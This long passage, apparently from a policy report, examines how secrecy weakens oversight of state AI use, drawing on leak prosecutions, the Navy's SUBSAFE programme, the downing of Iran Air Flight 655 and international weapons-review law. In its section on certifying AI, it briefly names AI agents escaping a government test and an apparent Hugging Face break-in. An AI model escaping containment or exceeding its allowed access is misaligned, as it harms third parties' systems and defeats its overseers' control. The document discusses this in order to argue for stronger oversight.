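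Journalists also did fairly well against subpoenas. The Justice Department withdrew demands for testimony from Washington Post and Wall Street Journal reporters after the newspapers challenged them (SEJ, *DOJ Drops Grand Jury Subpoenas To Force Post, WSJ Reporters To Testify*, 2026). In July it dropped subpoenas of three New York Times reporters who had written about a presidential jet donated by Qatar, and admitted legal errors in that case (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, 2026). Matthew Cole, a freelancer who had reported on a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea, was still fighting his subpoena in November.

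On November 10 a federal appeals court considered an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over a group of journalists' records. The investigation concerned one article about a top-secret military operation, but the order covered 18 months, in which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously required the order to be narrowed but refused to cancel it. Prosecutors may therefore still get records that identify the source they are looking for.

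The Pentagon has also made it harder for reporters to meet sources in person. In October 2025 it told them they could lose their building passes for soliciting information it had not authorized, and nearly every major news organization gave up its passes rather than accept the rules. The Pentagon later required reporters to have an escort inside, which would let officials see whom they met. Around July 1, 2026, a judge ordered it to lift the escort rule for the New York Times because the rule probably violated press freedom (Associated Press, *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight*, 2026). About two weeks later, an appeals panel voted 2–1 to keep the rule in place while the case continued (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*).

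Prosecutors have brought several cases against alleged sources. On October 5 they charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over a disclosure to the New York Times ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent. On October 23 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance. He is accused of repeatedly opening intelligence reports he did not need for his work, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Records of who opened a document make leakers much easier to catch than they were in Ellsberg's day.

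The government chooses which leaks to pursue, and officials who leak to promote a policy seldom face charges. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared the timing of airstrikes in Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal that accidentally included a journalist. Attorney General Pam Bondi indicated she did not expect a criminal investigation.

Reporters have won many of these disputes, but a potential source has to decide whether to talk before a court rules. A contractor who read about the search of Natanson's home might stay silent, even though Natanson later won.

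### Do leaks help enemies?

Some leaks clearly could do harm. A foreign government that learns how the United States intercepts its messages can change its codes, and if it learns who is informing on it, it can kill the informant. A leaker, like a judge, may not realize that a dull detail is dangerous. Careless handling can also do damage, even when no one means to inform the public. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, was sentenced to six months in prison in December 2026 for sending classified information to relatives (Associated Press, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026)). Prosecutors said that someone associated with the Iranian government had reached classified material by hacking his email, according to Law360's *John Bolton Pleads Guilty In Classified Info Case*.

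But courts have rarely been able to test such claims. In an Espionage Act case, prosecutors generally need to show only that a disclosure could cause harm, and most defendants plead guilty before a court examines even that. In the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases, judges had to predict the damage before publication. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case on the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication. Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, although any country it helped would probably have kept that secret.

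In 2010, officials said WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. At Manning's trial in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified that he knew of no one killed because the files had named them. Informants may still have fled or stopped cooperating, so his testimony doesn't show that the leak was harmless.

The evidence therefore supports punishing some disclosures, but it gives little reason to accept an official's prediction of harm without checking it. The executive order on classification already forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but their own agencies do most of the enforcement.

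### Which facts about AI could become secret?

Under that executive order, the government can classify information only if it owns, controls or produced the information, or if someone else produced it for the government. It can therefore keep a lot about military AI secret, but it ordinarily can't classify research that a company does on its own and with its own money. But it can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and Congress could try to create a "born secret" category for AI.

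| Fact | Could the government keep it secret now? | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| How often a military targeting model is wrong | Yes | Bomb damage and survivors' accounts |
| An accident inside a classified network | Yes | Probably nothing |
| The safety terms in a military contract | Often | Blacked-out pages |
| A developer's privately funded training method | Usually not, but the developer can | Fewer published papers |
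| A bomb design worked out by a commercial model | Yes, if it counts as Restricted Data | Probably nothing |

If the government's 1979 theory is right, a model could create a state secret by producing a bomb design on a private company's computer, even without access to any secret document. The company might then be barred from publishing the test results showing that its model was dangerous.

The Pentagon blacked out the "System Oversight" section of its contract papers with OpenAI, but readers could still tell that the section existed. Agencies sometimes reveal less. They can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the requested records if the answer would itself be secret. For certain FBI records on intelligence and terrorism, the law even lets the bureau respond as if the records did not exist.

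A halt in publication can reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Missing papers would reveal much less about AI, because developers already withhold a great deal for commercial reasons. In 2023 OpenAI left the model's size and training details out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. If a developer stopped publishing on some subject because the military had asked it to, outsiders would probably assume that it was protecting its products.

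## The loss of USS Thresher: when a state program checks itself

If courts, insurers and reporters can't see into a secret program, people inside the government have to find its faults. The US Navy has done this well with submarines. After *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing everyone aboard, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. When an admiral described the program to Congress 40 years later, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under it.

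### How Thresher sank

On April 10, 1963, *Thresher* was making a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast, after nine months in a shipyard. It carried 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians. Its class could dive to 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for other postwar submarines.

A Navy court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses, mostly behind closed doors, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* The court thought seawater had probably flooded the engine room through a hole two to five inches wide. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor, which left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

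The shipyard had a warning that *Thresher*'s pipe joints might be faulty. About 3,000 of them were sealed with silver alloy and exposed to full sea pressure. Workers checked 145 of these with a new ultrasonic test, but only where this would not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints could have been substandard, Sullivan told Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

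The exact cause is still disputed. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes that the escort ship heard the air blowing and the hull collapsing, but no major flooding. It suggests that slower leaks made the submarine too heavy. Outside researchers could examine the question properly only after a 2019 lawsuit forced the Navy to start releasing the records.

### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of the sinking. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

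Every job on those parts needs a written record, signed by the worker, showing that the material, the work and the tests met the requirements. Without the record, the Navy won't certify the part, however good the work was. The court of inquiry had struggled to confirm that one of *Thresher*'s seawater systems had passed its pressure test, because the paperwork was poor.

The Navy also separates the people who build submarines from those who check them. A program manager handles cost and schedule, engineers in another office set the technical requirements, and a safety office audits the work. Any of the three can block certification over an unresolved problem, and a new submarine can't leave for sea trials without certification. If a crew or shipyard later opens a certified system for repairs, it has to document the work and restore the certification.

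Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. From 1963 until Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had postponed some of its safety work to get it back to sea sooner. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have saved it, but investigators never agreed on what sank it.

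The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost six or seven more by 2003, so the improvement is still large. In 2005 the submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

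SUBSAFE has also had failures. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success," and staff who had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had just given its auditors an independent office, but they still missed a fraud at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, where a metallurgist falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about 30 years. A coworker noticed in 2017. Because the foundry's owner was a private company, the government could penalize it, and it paid $10.9 million to settle.

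### Why the Navy fixed the problem

The sailors' families could not sue over the sinking, because the Feres doctrine bars suits over deaths in military service. The Navy had no insurer and kept most of the evidence secret. But it had lost its most advanced submarine and the crew, and could not hide the loss from the public. Its own people also remained at risk. Sullivan said many designers and senior managers ride on each submarine's sea trials, so they have a personal reason to want the pipes to hold.

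The problem also suited engineers because its likely causes were physical. The engineers never learned exactly what had sunk *Thresher*, but they could list those causes and fix all of them. The auditors had clearances, so secrecy did not keep them from the shipyard or its records.

The Navy also had some outside oversight from Congress, whose Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held four days of hearings in 1963 and 1964, some of them in secret. Self-policing went much worse at the nuclear weapons plants, where much of the danger was to neighbors who didn't know about it.

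### The overseers who can see secrets

Secret programs rarely have anything like SUBSAFE. They depend more on congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Pentagon's independent weapons testers. All four can work with classified information, but several lost staff or influence in 2025 and 2026.

The testing office had the largest cuts. Congress created the office's top post, Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an antiaircraft gun called the Sergeant York had done badly in tests. The director can't veto a weapon, but a major program generally can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests to Congress. Bad test results can be enough to end a program. In 1985 the defense secretary canceled the Sergeant York after further tests, when it had already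 cost about $1.8 billion.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that took the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that staffing had partly recovered, to 45 posts, by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some were canceled or merged. Staff told GAO that they now had to assess weapons outside their expertise and had less secure space for classified work. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs.

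Hegseth said the office had duplicated work and the changes would save $300 million a year. Some of its work may well have been redundant, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to support the cuts, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The testing office still published an annual report in March 2026. By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed all of the testing office's annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

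The defense secretary can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations to protect secrets, but must tell Congress. A judge ruled that President Trump's firing of 17 inspectors general in January 2025 was illegal, but did not reinstate any of them. Government Executive (2026) reports that most of the replacements confirmed by May 2026 had worked in one of Trump's administrations, though his latest nominees were more typical. The inspectors' offices lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, according to *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026).

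Inspectors general still criticize powerful officials. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth's Signal messages about the Yemen strikes had put troops at risk, according to PBS. But an inspector general can't discipline a defense secretary, and Hegseth kept his job.

GAO is better protected, because it works for Congress and the president can't fire its head. House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by about half in 2025, but Congress kept its funding flat. But GAO can only make recommendations. In December 2025 it made 13 to the Pentagon on weapons testing, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August.

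Congress has the most power of the four, since its committees can question officials in secret and cut off money, but using that power takes a majority. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office in August 2026, but they were in the minority party and could not compel him to answer. Even a law may not be enough. In the 2026 defense act, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. The next budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

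### What the president requires of state AI

President Trump signed two directives on AI and national security in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. It gives the Pentagon and other agencies 30 days to prioritize defending their computer systems. It also sets up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the government will ask to see before release. The order rules out any mandatory license. It does not require agencies to test their own AI for accidents.

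The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, covers the government's own use of AI. In it, Trump orders agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable, to test it, and to obey the law and the Constitution. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must then review every year. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

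These are real duties, but officials inside the executive branch decide whether anyone has met them. The memorandum creates no independent auditor with the power to stop an unsafe system, and nobody can sue to enforce it. It provides for a classified annex, which may contain stricter rules or exceptions to the public ones. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, and it contains no explicit duty to report accidents.

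The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing careful governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Trump justifies it by saying that earlier rules slowed the military while its rivals kept building. People can also die because a system arrives late, but the pressure for speed makes it more important that somebody can say no.

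### Deeks's argument that AI weakens the overseers

Law professor Ashley Deeks would rely heavily on overseers like these, but she expects AI to make them less effective. She explains why in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, which the Miller Center excerpts in *Losing public law values*.

A government lawyer can ask an official to justify a decision, but may be unable to find out which factors shaped a model's output, or whether someone collected its training data without a required warrant. Engineers gain influence because they choose what the model should prioritize. Members of Congress have long had trouble with complicated secret technology, and few officials understand AI well enough to challenge the people who do. Deeks also predicts "double unaccountability." Secrecy already makes it hard to tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a drone strike, and if an AI system contributed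 to a mistake, the developer, the data supplier and the operator could also blame one another.

The best reply is that overseers can check a model in ways they can't check a person. They can run it thousands of times on the same case, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Testers can measure how often a model mistakes a farmer for a soldier without fully understanding the model, just as a submarine inspector can find a bad joint without a full theory of metal. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would help by making the Pentagon keep records of how autonomous weapons select targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

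Congress could also decide in advance who takes the blame. Deeks mentions that Volvo accepts responsibility for crashes caused by its self-driving cars, and an agency could do the same for any AI it uses.

The reply is a fairly good answer to the worry that nobody can explain a model's decisions. It does much less to address the shortage of people who can test models, and the Pentagon has just cut the office that employed many of its independent testers.

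### Would SUBSAFE work for AI?

The Navy's incentive to fix its submarines came largely from losing its own people. With AI, that depends on the use.

| Possible AI failure | Who is harmed | Would the agency notice? |
|---|---|---|
| An air defense system fires on friendly aircraft | American or allied crews | Yes, almost at once |
| Agents escape from a government test | Owners of other computers | Perhaps only if a victim complains |
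| A targeting model picks the wrong house | Foreign civilians | Only if someone investigates the strike |
| A screening model flags innocent travelers | The travelers | Rarely, since few learn why officials stopped them |

The first case has already happened with older automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later criticized how heavily the Patriot relied on automatic operation. The military would have had much less reason to investigate if the victims had been strangers whose deaths it never heard about.

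AI is also harder to certify than a submarine. SUBSAFE covers a short list of critical parts, but nobody can isolate the dangerous part of a model. Submarines serve for decades, while a new model may arrive every few months, and each replacement would need a new certificate under SUBSAFE's rules. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay."

An agency could instead certify the controls around the model, such as its network connections, its logs, the off switch and the human approval needed to fire. Such a program might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's engineers would have needed written proof that the test computers could not reach the internet, and a separate safety office could have stopped the test in June. Certification would protect foreign civilians less, because a targeting model could stay within its controls and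 still pick the wrong house.

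## Iran Air Flight 655: international law as a check on states

Even a certified targeting system could kill foreign civilians, who can't vote out the government that used it and usually can't sue it. International law offers them two indirect checks. Under the rules of state responsibility, their own government can demand that the other state answer for a wrongful act. A 1977 treaty also requires its members to determine whether using a new weapon would be lawful. Iran tried the first check after July 3, 1988, when the crew of an American warship with an advanced computerized combat system mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

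### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Since 1987, the US Navy had been protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers from Iranian attacks that grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats that, according to the Navy, had fired on the ship's helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military planes.

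*Vincennes* used Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and guides missiles toward them. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to. A sailor checking the airliner's identification signals picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The code probably came from a military plane on the ground, because his equipment was still reading signals from around the airport after the airliner had flown on.

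The ship radioed several warnings, but nobody answered. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner about eight nautical miles from the ship.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code linked to F-14s | A civilian code throughout |
| Altitude | Falling in the last minute | Rising the whole time, to about 13,500 feet |
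| Route | Turning into an attack position | Inside its airway, about three nautical miles from the center |

### What the Navy's inquiry found

The crew of the *Vincennes* reported shooting down an F-14. More than seven hours later, the ship's regional command still called the target a probable F-14, but noted that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. Admiral William Crowe, the top U.S. military officer, then told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour and was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists these among several claims that the inquiry contradicted.

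The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments on it. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone.

The false reports of a descent came mainly from one sailor, whose console would have shown the plane climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

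Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified plane was heading toward his ship and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crowe may be right about Rogers, but Fogarty listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, so the mistake removed one of the best reasons to hold fire.

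Crist gave the air warfare officer a letter of censure, which the defense secretary withdrew on Crowe's recommendation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and to test operators psychologically, but not to discipline anyone. Crowe put the principal blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. In 1992 he acknowledged that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

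As a check, the inquiry worked well at finding out what happened. It took less than seven weeks, and the ship's recordings let Fogarty correct the crew's memories and his superiors' public statements. The inquiry worked less well at assigning responsibility, because the military was judging itself.

### Why the families' lawsuit failed

Relatives of some of the victims sued in an American court. They accused the Navy of negligence and the companies that built Aegis of defective design. They lost both claims on appeal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

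Judge Stephen Reinhardt first rejected the government's argument that the case was too political for a court. In 1900 the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats, and he saw no reason why judges could not review this operation too, especially since the families were seeking only damages.

The combatant activities exception still barred the claim against the Navy. It applies only in "time of war," and Congress had not declared war on Iran. But Reinhardt noted that the United States had fought in Korea, Vietnam and Kuwait without a declaration. He held that the exception applies whenever the executive branch deliberately commits US forces to an organized series of significant clashes with another country's forces.

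Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits when making life-or-death decisions. War creates countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only those injured through negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harming enemy civilians while defending themselves. The third reason depends on the crew having acted in self-defense, but Reinhardt wrote that the result would have been the same if the Navy had shot down the airliner deliberately.

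He then extended the protection to the companies. In his view, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in wartime. He reasoned that holding the suppliers liable would create the duty Congress had meant to rule out.

### How *Koohi* stands after *Hencely*

*Hencely*, the 2026 ruling on the Bagram bombing, concerned only contractors, so it does not affect the part of *Koohi* that protects the government. The part that protects weapons makers looks weaker. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law can block a suit against a contractor only if the suit challenges something that can reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision. In *Koohi*, Reinhardt did not ask whether the Navy had ordered the features the families complained about. The *Hencely* majority did not mention *Koohi*, so lower courts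 will have to decide how much of it still applies.

The makers of Aegis might well win again, because a Navy captain decided to fire. But the families could answer that they were challenging the system's design, not the captain's decision. If the Navy had approved a detailed design for large screens that showed no altitude, the *Boyle* defense would probably protect the manufacturer. If the Navy had left that choice to the manufacturer, the families would have a much better argument than they had in 1992. They would still have to show that the screens caused the deaths, even though the correct altitude was available on nearby consoles. The family of someone killed on the advice of a badly designed AI model could make a similar argument and would have the same problem proving causation.

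### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran had more success. It sued the United States on May 17, 1989, at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries. The court can hear a case only if both countries consent. The United States had withdrawn its general consent a few years earlier, so Iran relied on treaties, including one on the safety of civil aviation, that let the court settle certain disputes between their members. The United States argued that these treaties did not cover the case.

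In August 1994, the two governments asked the court to postpone its hearings because they were negotiating, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). They settled on February 9, 1996, for $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim on average. The other $70 million settled separate financial claims between the two countries. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1996) records that the total included money from existing bank accounts.

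The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* notes that the United States had expressed "deep regret" for the loss of life, but contains no admission that the country had broken the law or owed anyone compensation. It also says that the settlement sets no legal precedent. Under the settlement, Iran gave up all further claims over the incident.

It is hard to know how much the case achieved. Within days of the shooting, President Reagan had offered to pay the families. *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries* is a legal memo for the US government on whether the Judgment Fund could cover the cost. It describes the offer as one of *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting that it is legally obliged to. Iran's suit may therefore have affected the amount and the timing more than the decision to pay.

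### Whose acts count as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the main statement of the rules on state responsibility, a set of articles. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. It can't use its own laws as an excuse, so the combatant activities exception would not have helped the United States at the International Court of Justice.

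Anything that soldiers, police officers or other officials do in their official role counts as the state's act, even if they disobey orders. The rules for contractors depend on what they do:

- A company that only sells the state a product acts for itself, so its mistakes in training a model are not automatically the state's.
- If the law gives a company government powers, such as running a prison, its use of those powers counts as the state's act, even if it breaks its instructions.
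- Other companies' acts count if the state instructed them or controlled the particular operation.

The third rule can be hard to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because there was too little evidence that the United States had controlled the operations in which they took place.

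Under *Hencely*, a contractor that ignores its orders becomes easier to sue in an American court, while the government remains immune. In international law, the state itself can be responsible when a contractor with government powers ignores its orders. The two systems could fill some of each other's gaps, though a victim might need an American lawyer to sue the contractor and a government willing to bring a claim against the state.

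A state responsible for a wrongful act has to stop it and make full reparation. That can mean restoring what it took, paying for damage that it can't undo, or formally acknowledging the wrong. Iran got money and an expression of regret for Flight 655, but no formal acknowledgment of wrongdoing.

Attributing the attack to the United States would have been easy in that case, since Rogers was a naval officer. It would have been harder to show that the United States had broken a rule. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not necessarily a violation. Iran could have argued that this mistake was unreasonable, because checking the right console would have corrected it. The United States could have replied that Rogers had very little time and was already in a fight. The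 court never decided the question. A state that killed civilians on an AI model's advice could raise the same defense, but it would be much less convincing if the state had known that the model often made such errors.

### When no state brings a claim

The victims' government controls the claim and can drop it or trade it for something else. Iran had political reasons to press its case against the United States, but a country that depended on American aid might not.

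People harmed by their own government may have no other state to bring a claim for them. In 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, many of them Iranians. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023, but they acted mainly for their own citizens and residents.

Iran would also struggle to sue over the 2026 airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, even though it sued over Flight 655 in 1989. Aviation treaties don't cover an attack on a school, and a friendship treaty that Iran had used in other cases against the United States ended in 2019. Iran could demand compensation through diplomats, but it probably couldn't get a ruling without American consent.

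### Article 36 reviews, step by step

A state can also prevent some violations by reviewing weapons in advance. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires more than 170 member states to conduct these reviews. The duty begins when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare." A state that buys a foreign weapon must do its own review, because it may have joined different treaties from the seller.

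Suppose an army wants a drone that uses an AI model to find and attack tanks. Its lawyers would first collect a description of the drone, its intended use and its test results. They would then ask four main questions:

1. Has the state joined a treaty that bans this type of weapon, as with chemical weapons or blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause injuries worse than any military purpose could justify?
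3. Can soldiers aim it at a military target and limit its effects?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Some lawyers would also ask whether the weapon violates "the dictates of public conscience," an old phrase in the law of war, but states disagree about whether that alone could make it illegal. The third question would matter most for this drone. The lawyers would judge its expected use, not every possible misuse. They might approve it for a desert battlefield but forbid it in a city, where it could mistake a bus for a tank.

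The treaty lets each state choose its reviewers. In the United States, military lawyers in each service conduct the reviews, while Sweden uses a group that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. No international body checks their conclusions, and the treaty does not require states to publish them. States usually keep the reviews secret because they describe what a weapon can do and how an enemy might defeat it. Exceptions include an American review of combat shotguns published in 1997. Researchers have generally found regular review procedures in only about 20 countries or fewer.

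The United States signed the 1977 treaty but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Pentagon has required its own legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. These reviews address much the same questions, but the Pentagon can change the procedure, and a foreign government can't accuse the United States of breaking Article 36.

### Where AI strains the reviews

Lawyers review a weapon on the assumption that soldiers will use roughly the same one. If the developer retrains the drone's model every few months, the lawyers have to decide which updates amount to a new weapon. Reviewing every update would be slow, but a small change in training can affect behavior that nobody meant to alter. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and send the model back to the lawyers if its error rate exceeded a limit they had set.

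Unpredictable behavior is a harder problem. Lawyers can ask how far a bomb usually lands from its target, but an AI model that is accurate in tests may fail in fog, or when the enemy paints its tanks an unusual color. The lawyers depend on the program's own engineers for evidence of such failures, and the engineers may not have thought to test for them. Reviewers can limit a model to the conditions in which testers have tried it, but commanders in a war will want to use it elsewhere.

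A model that only gives advice may never get a review. If an officer picks targets from a list that a model has ranked, one could argue that the missile is the weapon and the model is ordinary office software. States have not settled this question. Whether a model needs a review should probably depend on how much of its advice the officer can check. Rogers was free to disregard what he heard, but he had less than four minutes to decide, and his adviser did not look at the console in front of him. Staff working through hundreds of recommendations a day might check even less. A model used that way should get a review, because the army could easily act on its mistakes.

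### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban such weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

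Under that version, most new autonomous weapons that could kill people need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. They also need realistic testing and a legal review. Some weapons don't need the senior approval, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Aegis can be set to fire automatically in that role. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval for urgent military need.

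Some of these rules may have changed since President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update. Either way, the directive is an internal policy that the defense secretary can revise and outsiders can't enforce. Anthropic's refusal to permit lethal autonomous warfare would have been stricter, because the directive lets the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means.

### The decision in Geneva

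Many governments want international rules that don't depend on each military's own policy. When states met in Geneva in November 2026, they had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says that 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls under existing law. The paper also says that the Pentagon had set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

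The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate," so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They did not settle what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write it. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasized the new process, while ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasized the lack of a firm commitment.

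Løvold blames the consensus rule, which lets one country block what most others want. Supporters of a treaty could leave the UN process and write their own, as governments did for land mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. If both countries also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use them.

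Even a treaty that every country joined would bind governments, and AI companies would have to follow it only where national law or a contract required them to. But the treaty could require states to publish parts of their weapon reviews or report serious accidents to one another. A government would then be more likely to learn that another state's AI had killed its citizens, which it would have to know before bringing a claim.
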